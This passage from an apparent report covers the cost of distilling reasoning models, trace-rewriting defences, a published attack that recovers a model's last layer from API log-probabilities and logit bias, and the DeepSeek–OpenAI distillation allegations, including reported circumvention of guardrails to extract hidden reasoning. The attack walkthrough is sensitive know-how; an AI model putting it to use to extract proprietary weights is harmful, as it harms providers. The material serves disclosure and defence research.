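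| Sky-T1, 32 billion | QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes | 17,000 | — | $450 | 43.3 |
| Bespoke-Stratos, 32 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 17,000 | — | — | 63.3 |
| LIMO, 32 billion | People, R1 and other open models | Yes | 817 | — | — | 57.1 |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | QwQ-32B | Yes | 1.2 million | — | — | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | DeepSeek's own models | Yes | 800,000 | Own computing | About $24,000 (estimate) | 72.6 |

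Of these students, only s1 learned from a closed model's traces. The other projects could run their teachers on their own or rented chips, so no API provider could set a price, hide the reasoning or close an account. Their costs are therefore a poor guide to the cost of copying a proprietary model. The projects are more useful as evidence of how many traces a student needs.

That number also depends on how many solutions the copier throws away. NovaSky and Bespoke Labs kept only solutions that led to a correct answer. NovaSky's program for checking mathematics answers often failed to find the answer in the text, so it rejected many correct solutions. Bespoke Labs had GPT-4o-mini check the answers instead, and the share of solutions it kept rose from 25% to 73%. Paying a little for a better check could therefore cut the teacher bill by two-thirds.

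The count of 817 examples for LIMO leaves out much more of the work. Training on them took little computing, but choosing them took a great deal of computing and skilled labour. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small Qwen model could solve in a few attempts. They then had stronger models, including R1, try each remaining problem several times, and kept only the problems these models often failed. All the authors also helped examine the candidate solutions.

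Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, each with 31,600 examples, to find a good recipe. In the first stage alone, they compared 62 sources of questions and had R1 write as many as 1.96 million answers, more than the final dataset contains. Someone following the published recipe doesn't have to repeat this work.

DeepSeek's dataset gives a rough idea of what a large set would cost from a closed teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. That many output tokens would cost about $172,000 at $40 per million, or $2,150 at $0.50. The actual cost would be higher because DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. The training compute in the table, about 8,000 chip-hours, is extrapolated from s1's run on 59,000 examples and adjusted for the number and length of DeepSeek's examples.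 A different number of passes through the data would change it considerably.

### How much the student already knew

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning on a thousand examples "activated" an ability their student model already had, rather than teaching it to reason. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could already solve 84% of the MATH500 problems, and Alibaba had presumably exposed it to a great deal of reasoning in pretraining. Ye and colleagues argued the same and tested it by changing the base model.

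They trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but Alibaba had pretrained it on poorer data, especially in mathematics and programming. It scored 10.0 on AIME 2024, against 57.1 for the newer model, and 60.4 on MATH500, against 94.8. It is hard to say how much the older model gained without its scores before training, but the examples clearly did not make up for its weaker pretraining.

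Model size also mattered. NovaSky saw only modest gains in models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. One 14-billion-parameter model improved from 42.6% to 46.3% on a programming benchmark, and the smaller models often repeated themselves. Bespoke Labs did somewhat better with R1's traces, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 10 to 20. The 32-billion-parameter model it trained the same way scored 63.3.

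More data could make up for much of this difference. Guha and colleagues list four students that all started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The first student is Bespoke Labs' small model, which scored somewhat lower in this test than in Bespoke Labs' own. The number of examples explains only part of the improvement, because the researchers also changed the questions and, for the last student, the teacher. They also trained the same base model on the s1.1 and LIMO datasets, and both gave worse results than their own dataset. A thousand examples were enough for a good result with a 32-billion-parameter model, but the best results with 7-billion-parameter models took a million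 or more.

It is less clear that more data helps the larger model. With R1 as the teacher, AIME 2024 scores rose from 56.7 with 1,000 examples to 63.3 with 17,000 and 72.6 with DeepSeek's 800,000. But DeepSeek measured the 72.6 itself. Bespoke Labs got 66.7 for the same student, and a later table by Muennighoff and colleagues lists it at 58.3. Their table also includes AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba released the base model and so can't have been in its pretraining data. On that exam, s1.1 scored 50.0 and DeepSeek's student 49.6.

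So for competition mathematics, a thousand well-chosen traces may do as much for a strong base model as several hundred thousand. Programming is different. On the hardest problems in one coding benchmark, DeepSeek's student scored 38.2% and Bespoke Labs' scored 26.2%, although the two were close on easier ones. NovaSky also found that training on one skill could interfere with another. Its model scored 43.3 on AIME after training on only 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems, but the score fell to 36.7 when NovaSky added programming examples. The score returned to 43.3 only after NovaSky used harder problems of both kinds.

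The choice of teacher made a large difference, and the strongest model was not always the best teacher. With the same thousand questions, the student's AIME 2025 score was 26.7 after training on Gemini's traces and 50.0 after training on R1's. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7, a proprietary model newer than R1, and got a worse student. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B taught better than R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests they cared about. In these cases, a copier would have gained nothing by paying for the more expensive model.

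### Hiding the reasoning

Google soon stopped showing Gemini's full traces, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects, which also mentions that prominent early research had built on the traces. A copier can no longer repeat the s1 procedure on Gemini, or on the current OpenAI and Anthropic models, which also hide the original reasoning.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) write in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that providers usually either withhold the reasoning trace or replace it with a short summary. The researchers assume that this can prevent distillation, but experiments suggest that it only reduces what a copier gains.

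In the web-agent study, withholding the teacher's reasoning trace lowered the student's success rate by 7.9 percentage points, or about a fifth, but the student still learned from the recorded actions. The loss is probably larger on problems that need long calculation, because a final answer contains much less of the work than a list of actions does.

Training on summaries of a model's reasoning may work less well than training on no reasoning at all. In the same study, another student learned from Google's Gemini 3 Pro at a setting that allowed more thinking, and it completed only 24.4% of the tasks, compared with 33.6% for the student that saw no reasoning. The researchers' explanation is that the teacher did more of its thinking internally and wrote a more condensed account of it, which taught the student less. This is only a hypothesis, since they did not compare a full trace with a summary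 of it.

Ye and colleagues found a similar result. They collected solutions of five quality levels to 500 problems and trained a model on each level. The lowest-quality solutions resembled summaries, with mostly basic steps, little explanation and hardly any checking. The model trained on them scored about 15 points lower on AIME 2024 than the one trained on the best solutions.

Ding and colleagues looked for a way to keep traces readable but make them worse training material. Their method depends on which tokens change the student most. If the student gives probability p_i to each token i in its vocabulary, and the teacher actually wrote token y, the squared size of the gradient with respect to the student's raw scores is

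Σ_i p_i² + 1 − 2p_y

This is close to zero when the student gives the teacher's token a high probability and large when it gives the token a low one. The researchers found that many of the low-probability tokens belonged to remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which contain almost no mathematics. They had a small model delete these remarks and move each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that led to it. A human reader can follow that order, but a student trained on it has to state each result before working it out.

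Rewriting the traces added about 4% to the computing needed to run the teacher. Thirty-one people each compared two rewritten traces with the originals, and most judged them about as informative. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 46.88 on AIME 2024 after training on the rewritten traces, down from 54.17 with the originals. Different groups measured scores of 16.5 to 26.7 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before any such training, so this kind of protection would leave a copier with most of the benefit.

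A copier can also get reasoning traces from open-weight models. Sky-T1, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThinker3 all learned to reason at length this way, and s1.1 did better with R1's traces than s1 had done with Gemini's. Hiding the trace therefore mainly protects abilities that open models don't yet have. Even for those, a copier can buy the closed model's final answers and have another model write reasoning to go with them. *TraceForge* (2026) develops this technique using the student's own style of reasoning. The copier would then pay for both the hidden reasoning tokens and the substitute reasoning.

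## Recovering one layer of OpenAI's models for $4 to an estimated $8,000

In November 2023, Carlini and colleagues built an attack that computes the last layer of a language model from ordinary API responses. Recovering the layer cost $4 for the smallest OpenAI model they attacked and an estimated $8,000 for the most expensive. That money paid for extracting the model's own parameters, not for training a student model to imitate it. The attack relied on two API options that OpenAI and Google restricted before the researchers published it in March 2024.

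### Logits, log-probabilities and logit bias

A language model's raw score z for each token in its vocabulary is called a logit. An API that reports the resulting probabilities p usually gives their logarithms:

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The last term is the same for every token, so two tokens' log-probabilities differ by the same amount as their logits. The attack needs only these differences.

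Logit bias lets a customer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the model picks the next token. OpenAI allowed customers to bias up to 300 tokens per request, with values from −100 to 100. In practice, −100 bans a token and 100 forces it. Customers use logit bias to block unwanted words or to restrict the model to a fixed set of answers.

In 2023 OpenAI's API also returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. With both options, a customer could find the logit of any token, however unlikely. Suppose R is the token that the model would normally pick. The customer adds a large bias B to four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside R. If y is the log-probability that the API returns, then for each biased token i

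z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query gives four scores relative to R. The customer works through the whole vocabulary four tokens at a time to get the complete output vector for one prompt, which has one number for every token.

### Finding the hidden dimension

A language model condenses everything it has read so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The projection layer W is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and h columns, and it turns the hidden state g(p) for a prompt p into the logits:

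z = W · g(p)

The number h is the model's hidden dimension, or width, and is much smaller than the number of tokens in its vocabulary. OpenAI's ada, for example, had a hidden dimension of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000.

Every output vector is a combination of the columns of W, so the outputs can't vary in more than h independent directions. For example, if a model has two numbers in its hidden state and three tokens in its vocabulary, each output is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. Two outputs are normally enough to determine that plane, and later ones are combinations of those two. For ada, 1,024 outputs are normally enough to determine the subspace that contains all its outputs, within a space of 50,000 dimensions.

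To find h, the attacker collects more outputs than the likely value of h, arranges them as the columns of a matrix Q, and computes its singular values. These measure how far the outputs spread in each independent direction. With perfect arithmetic, exactly h of them would be above zero. Rounding errors make the rest small but nonzero, so Carlini and colleagues sorted the values from largest to smallest and looked for the place where they fall by the largest factor.

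The researchers tested the method on six open models whose number of dimensions they already knew. The estimate was off by at most one for five of them, including LLaMA 65B, which has 8,192 dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, the method found 757 dimensions instead of 768, because about a dozen vary so little that they disappear in low-precision arithmetic.

An attacker who wants only the dimension, h, needs scores for slightly more than h tokens rather than complete output vectors. This makes finding the dimension much cheaper than recovering the layer.

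### Why the matrix comes back scrambled

The same calculation gives the layer itself. Q equals W times a matrix of hidden states, and singular value decomposition splits Q into three factors, U, Σ and the transpose of V. The product of the first two is

U · Σ = W · G

where G is an unknown matrix with h rows and h columns. The attacker therefore gets W mixed up by G, or "up to a linear transformation".

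More queries can't remove G completely, because different models can give identical outputs. If W were multiplied by an invertible matrix S, and the earlier layers were adjusted to multiply every hidden state by the inverse of S, the two changes would cancel out. In the example with three tokens, this changes the axes on the plane without moving the points.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had to find the G that best aligned their result with the real weights, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. The typical error after alignment was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, a larger OpenAI model. For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix was off by about 0.02 in the tests on open models.

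### How 13 million readings could cost $4

The number of queries for ada follows from the size of the layer:

50,000 tokens ÷ 4 scores per query = 12,500 queries per output vector

12,500 × 1,024 output vectors = 12.8 million queries

A few extra vectors improve the precision, so the total is roughly 13 million, within the paper's bound of 20 million.

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, gives ada's price as $0.40 per million tokens. At that price, $4 bought 10 million tokens, less than one for each of the 13 million queries. Each query needs at least one token of input and one of output, so the queries would have cost at least $10.40.

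Carlini and colleagues brought the cost down by getting many readings from one request. They gave one token, x, such a large bias that the model wrote it over and over. Four other tokens got a smaller bias, enough to put them in the top five but not enough to displace x. The API returned five log-probabilities at every position. Each position also followed a different text (the prompt, then the prompt and one x, then the prompt and two), so each reading belonged to a different output vector. A request with m repetitions uses 1 + m tokens and gives 4m scores. As m grows, the cost approaches one token for every four scores:

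13 million tokens × $0.40 per million = $5.20

The reported bill was $4. For babbage, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a price of $0.50 per million tokens, the same calculation gives $12.80, compared with a reported bill of $12. The calculation is slightly too high in both cases, and the paper doesn't break the bills down further.

Repetition also saves time. If a provider allowed 10,000 requests a minute, 13 million separate requests would take about 22 hours. Taking 100 readings per request would cut that to 13 minutes.

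### Which attacks the researchers ran

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five models and confirmed that they had found the right hidden dimension for each.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of the layer | Did they recover the layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | Yes |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | Yes |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 | No, estimated cost |
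| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 | No, estimated cost |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 | No, estimated cost |

They ran the dimension attack on all five models. The paper says in one sentence that the layer attack also worked on all five, but its results table has measured errors only for ada and babbage. For the other three, the table marks the layer attack as not implemented, to protect the weights, and gives costs estimated from each model's size.

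The paper's abstract gives a figure of "under $20" for ada and babbage, which cost $16 together, and "under $2,000" for "gpt-3.5-turbo". The second figure matches the estimate for the instruct version. The estimate for the chat version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, is four times as high. Part of the difference may come from a fixed overhead of about seven tokens that the researchers report for each gpt-3.5-turbo query.

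### What the attack left out

The attack recovers none of the layers that compute the hidden state, so it doesn't produce a working model. The projection layer it does recover also holds a small share of a model's parameters. In LLaMA 7B, with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, that layer has about 131 million of the 7 billion parameters, or less than 2%.

The hidden dimension is somewhat useful to a competitor because it often indicates a model's total size. Carlini and colleagues wrote that knowing the layer appeared to have no immediate practical consequences. They worried more that someone might extend the attack, although they saw no obvious way to do so. The method depends on the last step being linear, and a single nonlinear step breaks it.

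*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that the obstacle is more basic than a missing technique. Khilar built a toy network with a hidden dimension of 64 and inputs that varied in only eight directions. In the layer below the projection, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in one weight matrix had no effect on any output, because they concerned directions that the inputs never took. Adding a pair of neurons that cancelled each other out also left the outputs unchanged, so no set of queries could distinguish these versions of the network. The proportion with no effect would differ in a real model, whose inputs vary much more, and Khilar leaves a general proof for realistic models open.

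Even a sharper version of the same layer would be expensive. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the projection, which puts all hidden states on a sphere. The projection stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who can fit that ellipsoid learns W up to a rotation or reflection, which removes about half of the unknown numbers in G. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, calculated what the necessary outputs would cost at OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

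| Model | Output vectors needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at gpt-4-turbo's price | 33.6 million | About $16.5 million |

For babbage-002, this is 88 times the estimate for the ordinary attack. The number of vectors grows with the square of the hidden dimension, and the cost grows slightly faster than the cube. The computation is an even greater obstacle. Extrapolating from small cases, the researchers estimated that fitting the ellipsoid of a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on their 64 processors, though they warned against taking the figure too seriously.

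### The same discovery at another university

The same three researchers, at the University of Southern California, had independently discovered the basic attack. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the cost of collecting the complete set of outputs for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The estimate was $410 if the API always returned the same probabilities for the same query. OpenAI's API didn't, and appeared to switch at random among several slightly different sets of probabilities. With four such sets, the estimate rose to $2,724, close to the lower of the two gpt-3.5 estimates by Carlini and colleagues.

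In February 2024, Carlini and colleagues also tried the attack on gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two and errors in the data can only make the dimension look larger. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters. The guess remains unconfirmed because OpenAI had asked them not to publish the number.

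Finlayson and colleagues thought the leak was useful to customers. Every model has a different space of possible outputs, and that space changes when the developer retrains the model, so a customer could use it to check whether a provider had quietly replaced a model. If the outputs changed but the space didn't, the provider had probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only some of the layers. The researchers argued that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers, because knowing the hidden dimension doesn't help a competitor improve its own model.

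Their method also makes it cheaper to get the full probabilities that Hinton's kind of distillation uses. Once an attacker has mapped the space of possible outputs, they can work out a complete new output vector with about 800 API calls instead of 20,000. At 800 calls for every token of training text, building a dataset this way would still be expensive.

### Defences and what they cost customers

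Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited how customers could use logit bias and log-probabilities together. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't exposed.

The restriction makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A customer who can't see log-probabilities can still raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed gives the token's logit. The best version of this search, which adjusts many tokens at once, took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query before the restriction. For ada, that would be about 190 million queries. At two tokens per query, they would have cost about $150 at ada's price, far more than $4 but still hardly a deterrent. Under simplifying assumptions,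 Carlini and colleagues showed that any attack of this kind needs at least about half as many queries.

The increase matters more for a larger model. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a simple search would cost $16,384 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, 40 times their lowest estimate. Even that looks too low, because it is based on eight steps per token, and repeatedly halving the range would take about 27 to reach the precision they specify. That would bring the total to around $54,000. The more efficient search by Carlini and colleagues would cost less.

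Milder restrictions can fail altogether. Suppose an API reveals only the top token's log-probability and permits no bias except −1. A customer can query it once without a bias and once with a bias of −1 on some unlikely token t. Lowering t makes the top token very slightly more likely. If the top token's log-probability is y in the first case and y′ in the second, the probability of t is

p_t = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

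This works in principle for every token, although the differences are so small that the results are much less precise.

Removing logit bias would stop all these attacks, but customers would lose a tool for controlling the model's output. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve one of its main uses. Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of biased queries per prompt, since the attack needs at least h scores for each prompt. To enforce the limit, the provider would have to keep records of everyone's prompts and pool them across customers to catch an attacker with several accounts, which creates a privacy risk. The limit would also have to be unrelated to the real hidden dimension, or it would reveal it.

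A provider can also add random noise to the logits, but enough noise to stop the attack may make the log-probabilities less useful to honest customers. Noise also protects the matrix better than the dimension. In Khilar's toy network, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still found the correct dimension of 64 when the noise was as large as the typical logit. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) therefore focuses on protecting the dimension, using changes to the logits inspired by the hidden marks that some developers put in generated text. Carlini and colleagues had earlier used a simpler method, adding small random components to the final layer of GPT-2 Small so that it appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

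### What APIs reveal now

For a while after 2024, the attack remained possible on some models at a higher cost. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) notes that OpenAI's API still offered logit bias and the top token's log-probability, which together let a customer work out the log-probability of any other token. By September 2025, according to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

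OpenAI still describes logit bias and log-probabilities in its 2026 API reference, but warns that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. A third-party guide, *openai chat completions*, lists both options as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. There have been exceptions among models that answer without reasoning. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias but not requests for log-probabilities. The slower search would still be possible on such a model.

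OpenAI shut down two of the original targets, ada and babbage, on 4 January 2024. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party list, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the other three.

Restricting log-probabilities may do little to stop someone who wants to copy a model's abilities. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on school mathematics problems, raising its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then used it as a teacher for students that started from the same base model. A student recovered 12% of the teacher's improvement when trained on only the teacher's top scores for each problem, 56% when trained on its scores for the whole vocabulary, and 96% when trained on its written solutions.

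The comparison somewhat favours text, because the students trained on scores received them only for the problems, not for each step of a solution. The experiment also used a very small model and a teacher closely related to its students. But the most successful student needed only the teacher's text, which the restrictions on logit bias and log-probabilities do not block.

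## DeepSeek and OpenAI: an allegation without a published bill

The best-known accusation of copying through an API is that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. It dates from the last week of January 2025, days after R1's release. OpenAI, a congressional committee and three US agencies have since repeated and extended it, but none of them has published how many exchanges DeepSeek had with OpenAI's models or what those exchanges cost. The two dollar amounts usually cited in this argument, $5.6 million and $294,000, are DeepSeek's own figures for computing costs and include no payment to OpenAI.

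### What OpenAI, Microsoft and the White House said in January 2025

In autumn 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, and Microsoft notified OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) attributes this account to unnamed sources, who did not say how much data the group took or from which models. The timing would fit equally well with DeepSeek's R1, since o1-preview had come out that September, or its V3, which was released in December.

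David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, went further on 28 January, telling Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. He did not describe the evidence. An OpenAI spokesperson said the next day that the company was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). OpenAI offered no proof, as Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* noted. Microsoft declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Bloomberg.

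DeepSeek had also used the word "distilled" in its own research, but for the smaller students that it had trained from R1.

### The House committee's report of April 2025

The bipartisan US House Select Committee on China concluded in a report published on 16 April 2025 that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as a finding, without that qualification, that DeepSeek had trained its model on material unlawfully obtained from American models.

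The committee gave more detail than anyone had in January. Industry leaders told it that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. The number of accounts is a poor guide to the volume of requests, because one account with a high rate limit can send more than hundreds with low ones.

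OpenAI also told the committee that an internal review had found that DeepSeek employees got around its models' guardrails "to extract reasoning outputs". This charge is more specific than ordinary distillation. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so a copier who wanted them had to trick the model into writing its reasoning in the visible answer. OpenAI also said that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its own models, and that DeepSeek employees had used OpenAI models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data.

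The committee published the conclusions of OpenAI's review without the usage records behind them. The resemblance in phrasing is weak evidence by itself, because a base model can pick up another model's phrasing from answers people have posted online, and two models trained by reinforcement learning on similar problems may develop similar habits. The alleged circumvention of the guardrails would be much stronger evidence, but only OpenAI can check whether it happened.

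### DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1

DeepSeek gave its fullest account in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. *DeepSeek-R1* says in its supplementary material that DeepSeek trained V3-Base, the base model for R1, only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denied intentionally including OpenAI's synthetic data in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining. If OpenAI's answers reached V3-Base only through web pages, DeepSeek paid OpenAI nothing for them.

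The rest of the paper describes how a model can learn to reason without a teacher. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, a program checked the final answers, and training made the kinds of reasoning that had led to correct answers more likely. With 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps, R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million of its own attempts. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly below the finished R1's 79.8%.

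R1 took several more steps:

1. DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems, and then people and V3 rewrote the solutions to make them readable. Fine-tuning on these gave R1 its conversational style of reasoning.
2. A further round of reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning.
3. The improved model wrote the reasoning examples, about 600,000 of the 800,000 in DeepSeek's fine-tuning dataset. The rest were of other kinds, such as writing and translation, and came partly from V3's fine-tuning data.
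4. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on all 800,000 examples and finished with more reinforcement learning.

If this account is accurate, R1 got most of its mathematical ability from its own attempts, and OpenAI's hidden traces were unnecessary. OpenAI's models could still have helped, though. The paper notes that V3-Base's pretraining data included a good deal of step-by-step reasoning, and some of that may have come from OpenAI's models through the web.

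DeepSeek's explicit denial also covers only the pretraining of the base model, while OpenAI's letter was about reasoning outputs, grading and filtering, which belong mostly to later stages. The paper names V3 as the judge of answers that a simple program couldn't check, but OpenAI says that its own models did some of the grading. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek used OpenAI's models in early experiments and its own in the final run.

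### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

OpenAI renewed the accusation in a memo to the same House committee on 12 February 2026. By then the accusation also covered DeepSeek's next model. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work and had adopted "new, obfuscated methods" to evade OpenAI's defences.

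The methods resemble those in the 2025 report but involve more intermediaries. An internal review suggested that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed OpenAI's models through third-party routers, which forward requests and can hide their origin. Employees had also written code to collect outputs from American models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, adds that DeepSeek used unauthorised resellers.

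OpenAI again reported the results of its own review and published no count of exchanges or tokens, so this is better described as new allegations than as "new evidence", as FDD called it. OpenAI declined to comment on the memo, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to requests for comment.

### The advisory of September 2026

The US government also made the accusation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek's organised campaign began in late 2024 or earlier and produced training data for several models, including R1. They made similar charges against five other Chinese companies and thought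 the Chinese government probably knew.

The agencies list twelve American models and nine areas of knowledge or ability that DeepSeek allegedly distilled. The areas include legal work, creative writing, answering questions and acting as an agent. Mathematics, one of R1's strongest subjects, is not on the list, though the agencies say elsewhere that DeepSeek also targeted reasoning.

The agencies' figure of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" covers all six companies and several American providers. ＠IT's *「中国AIがClaudeやGPTから数十億トークン抽出」 米当局が暴いた「知識蒸留」の実態* (2026), a Japanese summary of the advisory, reports that the companies sent between thousands and millions of queries in each subject area, over periods from days to months. There is no separate figure for DeepSeek or for its use of OpenAI's models. The agencies stated their findings as fact but did not publish the records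 behind them, so outsiders can't check the findings. Intelligence agencies often have reasons to withhold such records, so their absence isn't a sign that the findings are wrong.

The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations" and attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Her reported remarks did not address the specific claims about DeepSeek.

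A fuller defence had appeared in May, in answer to earlier American accusations. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that training on a stronger model's outputs is normal practice and was used to build Alpaca and Vicuna. It accuses the United States of a double standard, because the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built a model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also argues that distillation can't supply the new architectures and the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's models.

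The last argument is consistent with what DeepSeek published about R1-Zero. The Cursor example is less convincing, since Moonshot had released Kimi's weights for others to build on, while OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to train competitors. This is mainly a defence of distillation, not a denial that DeepSeek did it. Some Chinese researchers seem to accept that the practice is widespread. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan as saying that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS takes this to mean distillation, though the quote mentions neither distillation nor DeepSeek.

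### Most of the listed models came out after R1

According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled the twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not exact OpenAI model names. The first could be GPT-4o mini (July 2024) or GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025), and the second is probably GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025).

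The table shows the other ten models and the first DeepSeek release that could plausibly have used each.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | First DeepSeek release that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 |
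| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, if DeepSeek worked very fast, or V3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Later versions can explain much of the list. DeepSeek kept the name V3 for new models throughout 2025, so "V3" might include V3.1 and V3.2. The Gemini entries fit the updated R1, and FDD mentions that some developers accused DeepSeek of training that version on Gemini's outputs.

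But later versions don't explain everything, because DeepSeek last updated R1 in May 2025, before GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, which is also too late for "mid-2025". The agencies may have gathered evidence of the company's use of American models over a longer period and attributed all of it to DeepSeek's two most famous models.

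The list also leaves out o1, which was OpenAI's main reasoning model when DeepSeek was developing R1. o1 is also the most likely source of the "reasoning outputs" in OpenAI's letter to Congress. The advisory is therefore poor evidence about the original R1, even if DeepSeek did everything described in it.

### What $5.6 million and $294,000 paid for

The NSA, CISA and FBI also call DeepSeek's "publicly quoted training costs of $5.6M" misleading because the figure omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek acquired through distillation.

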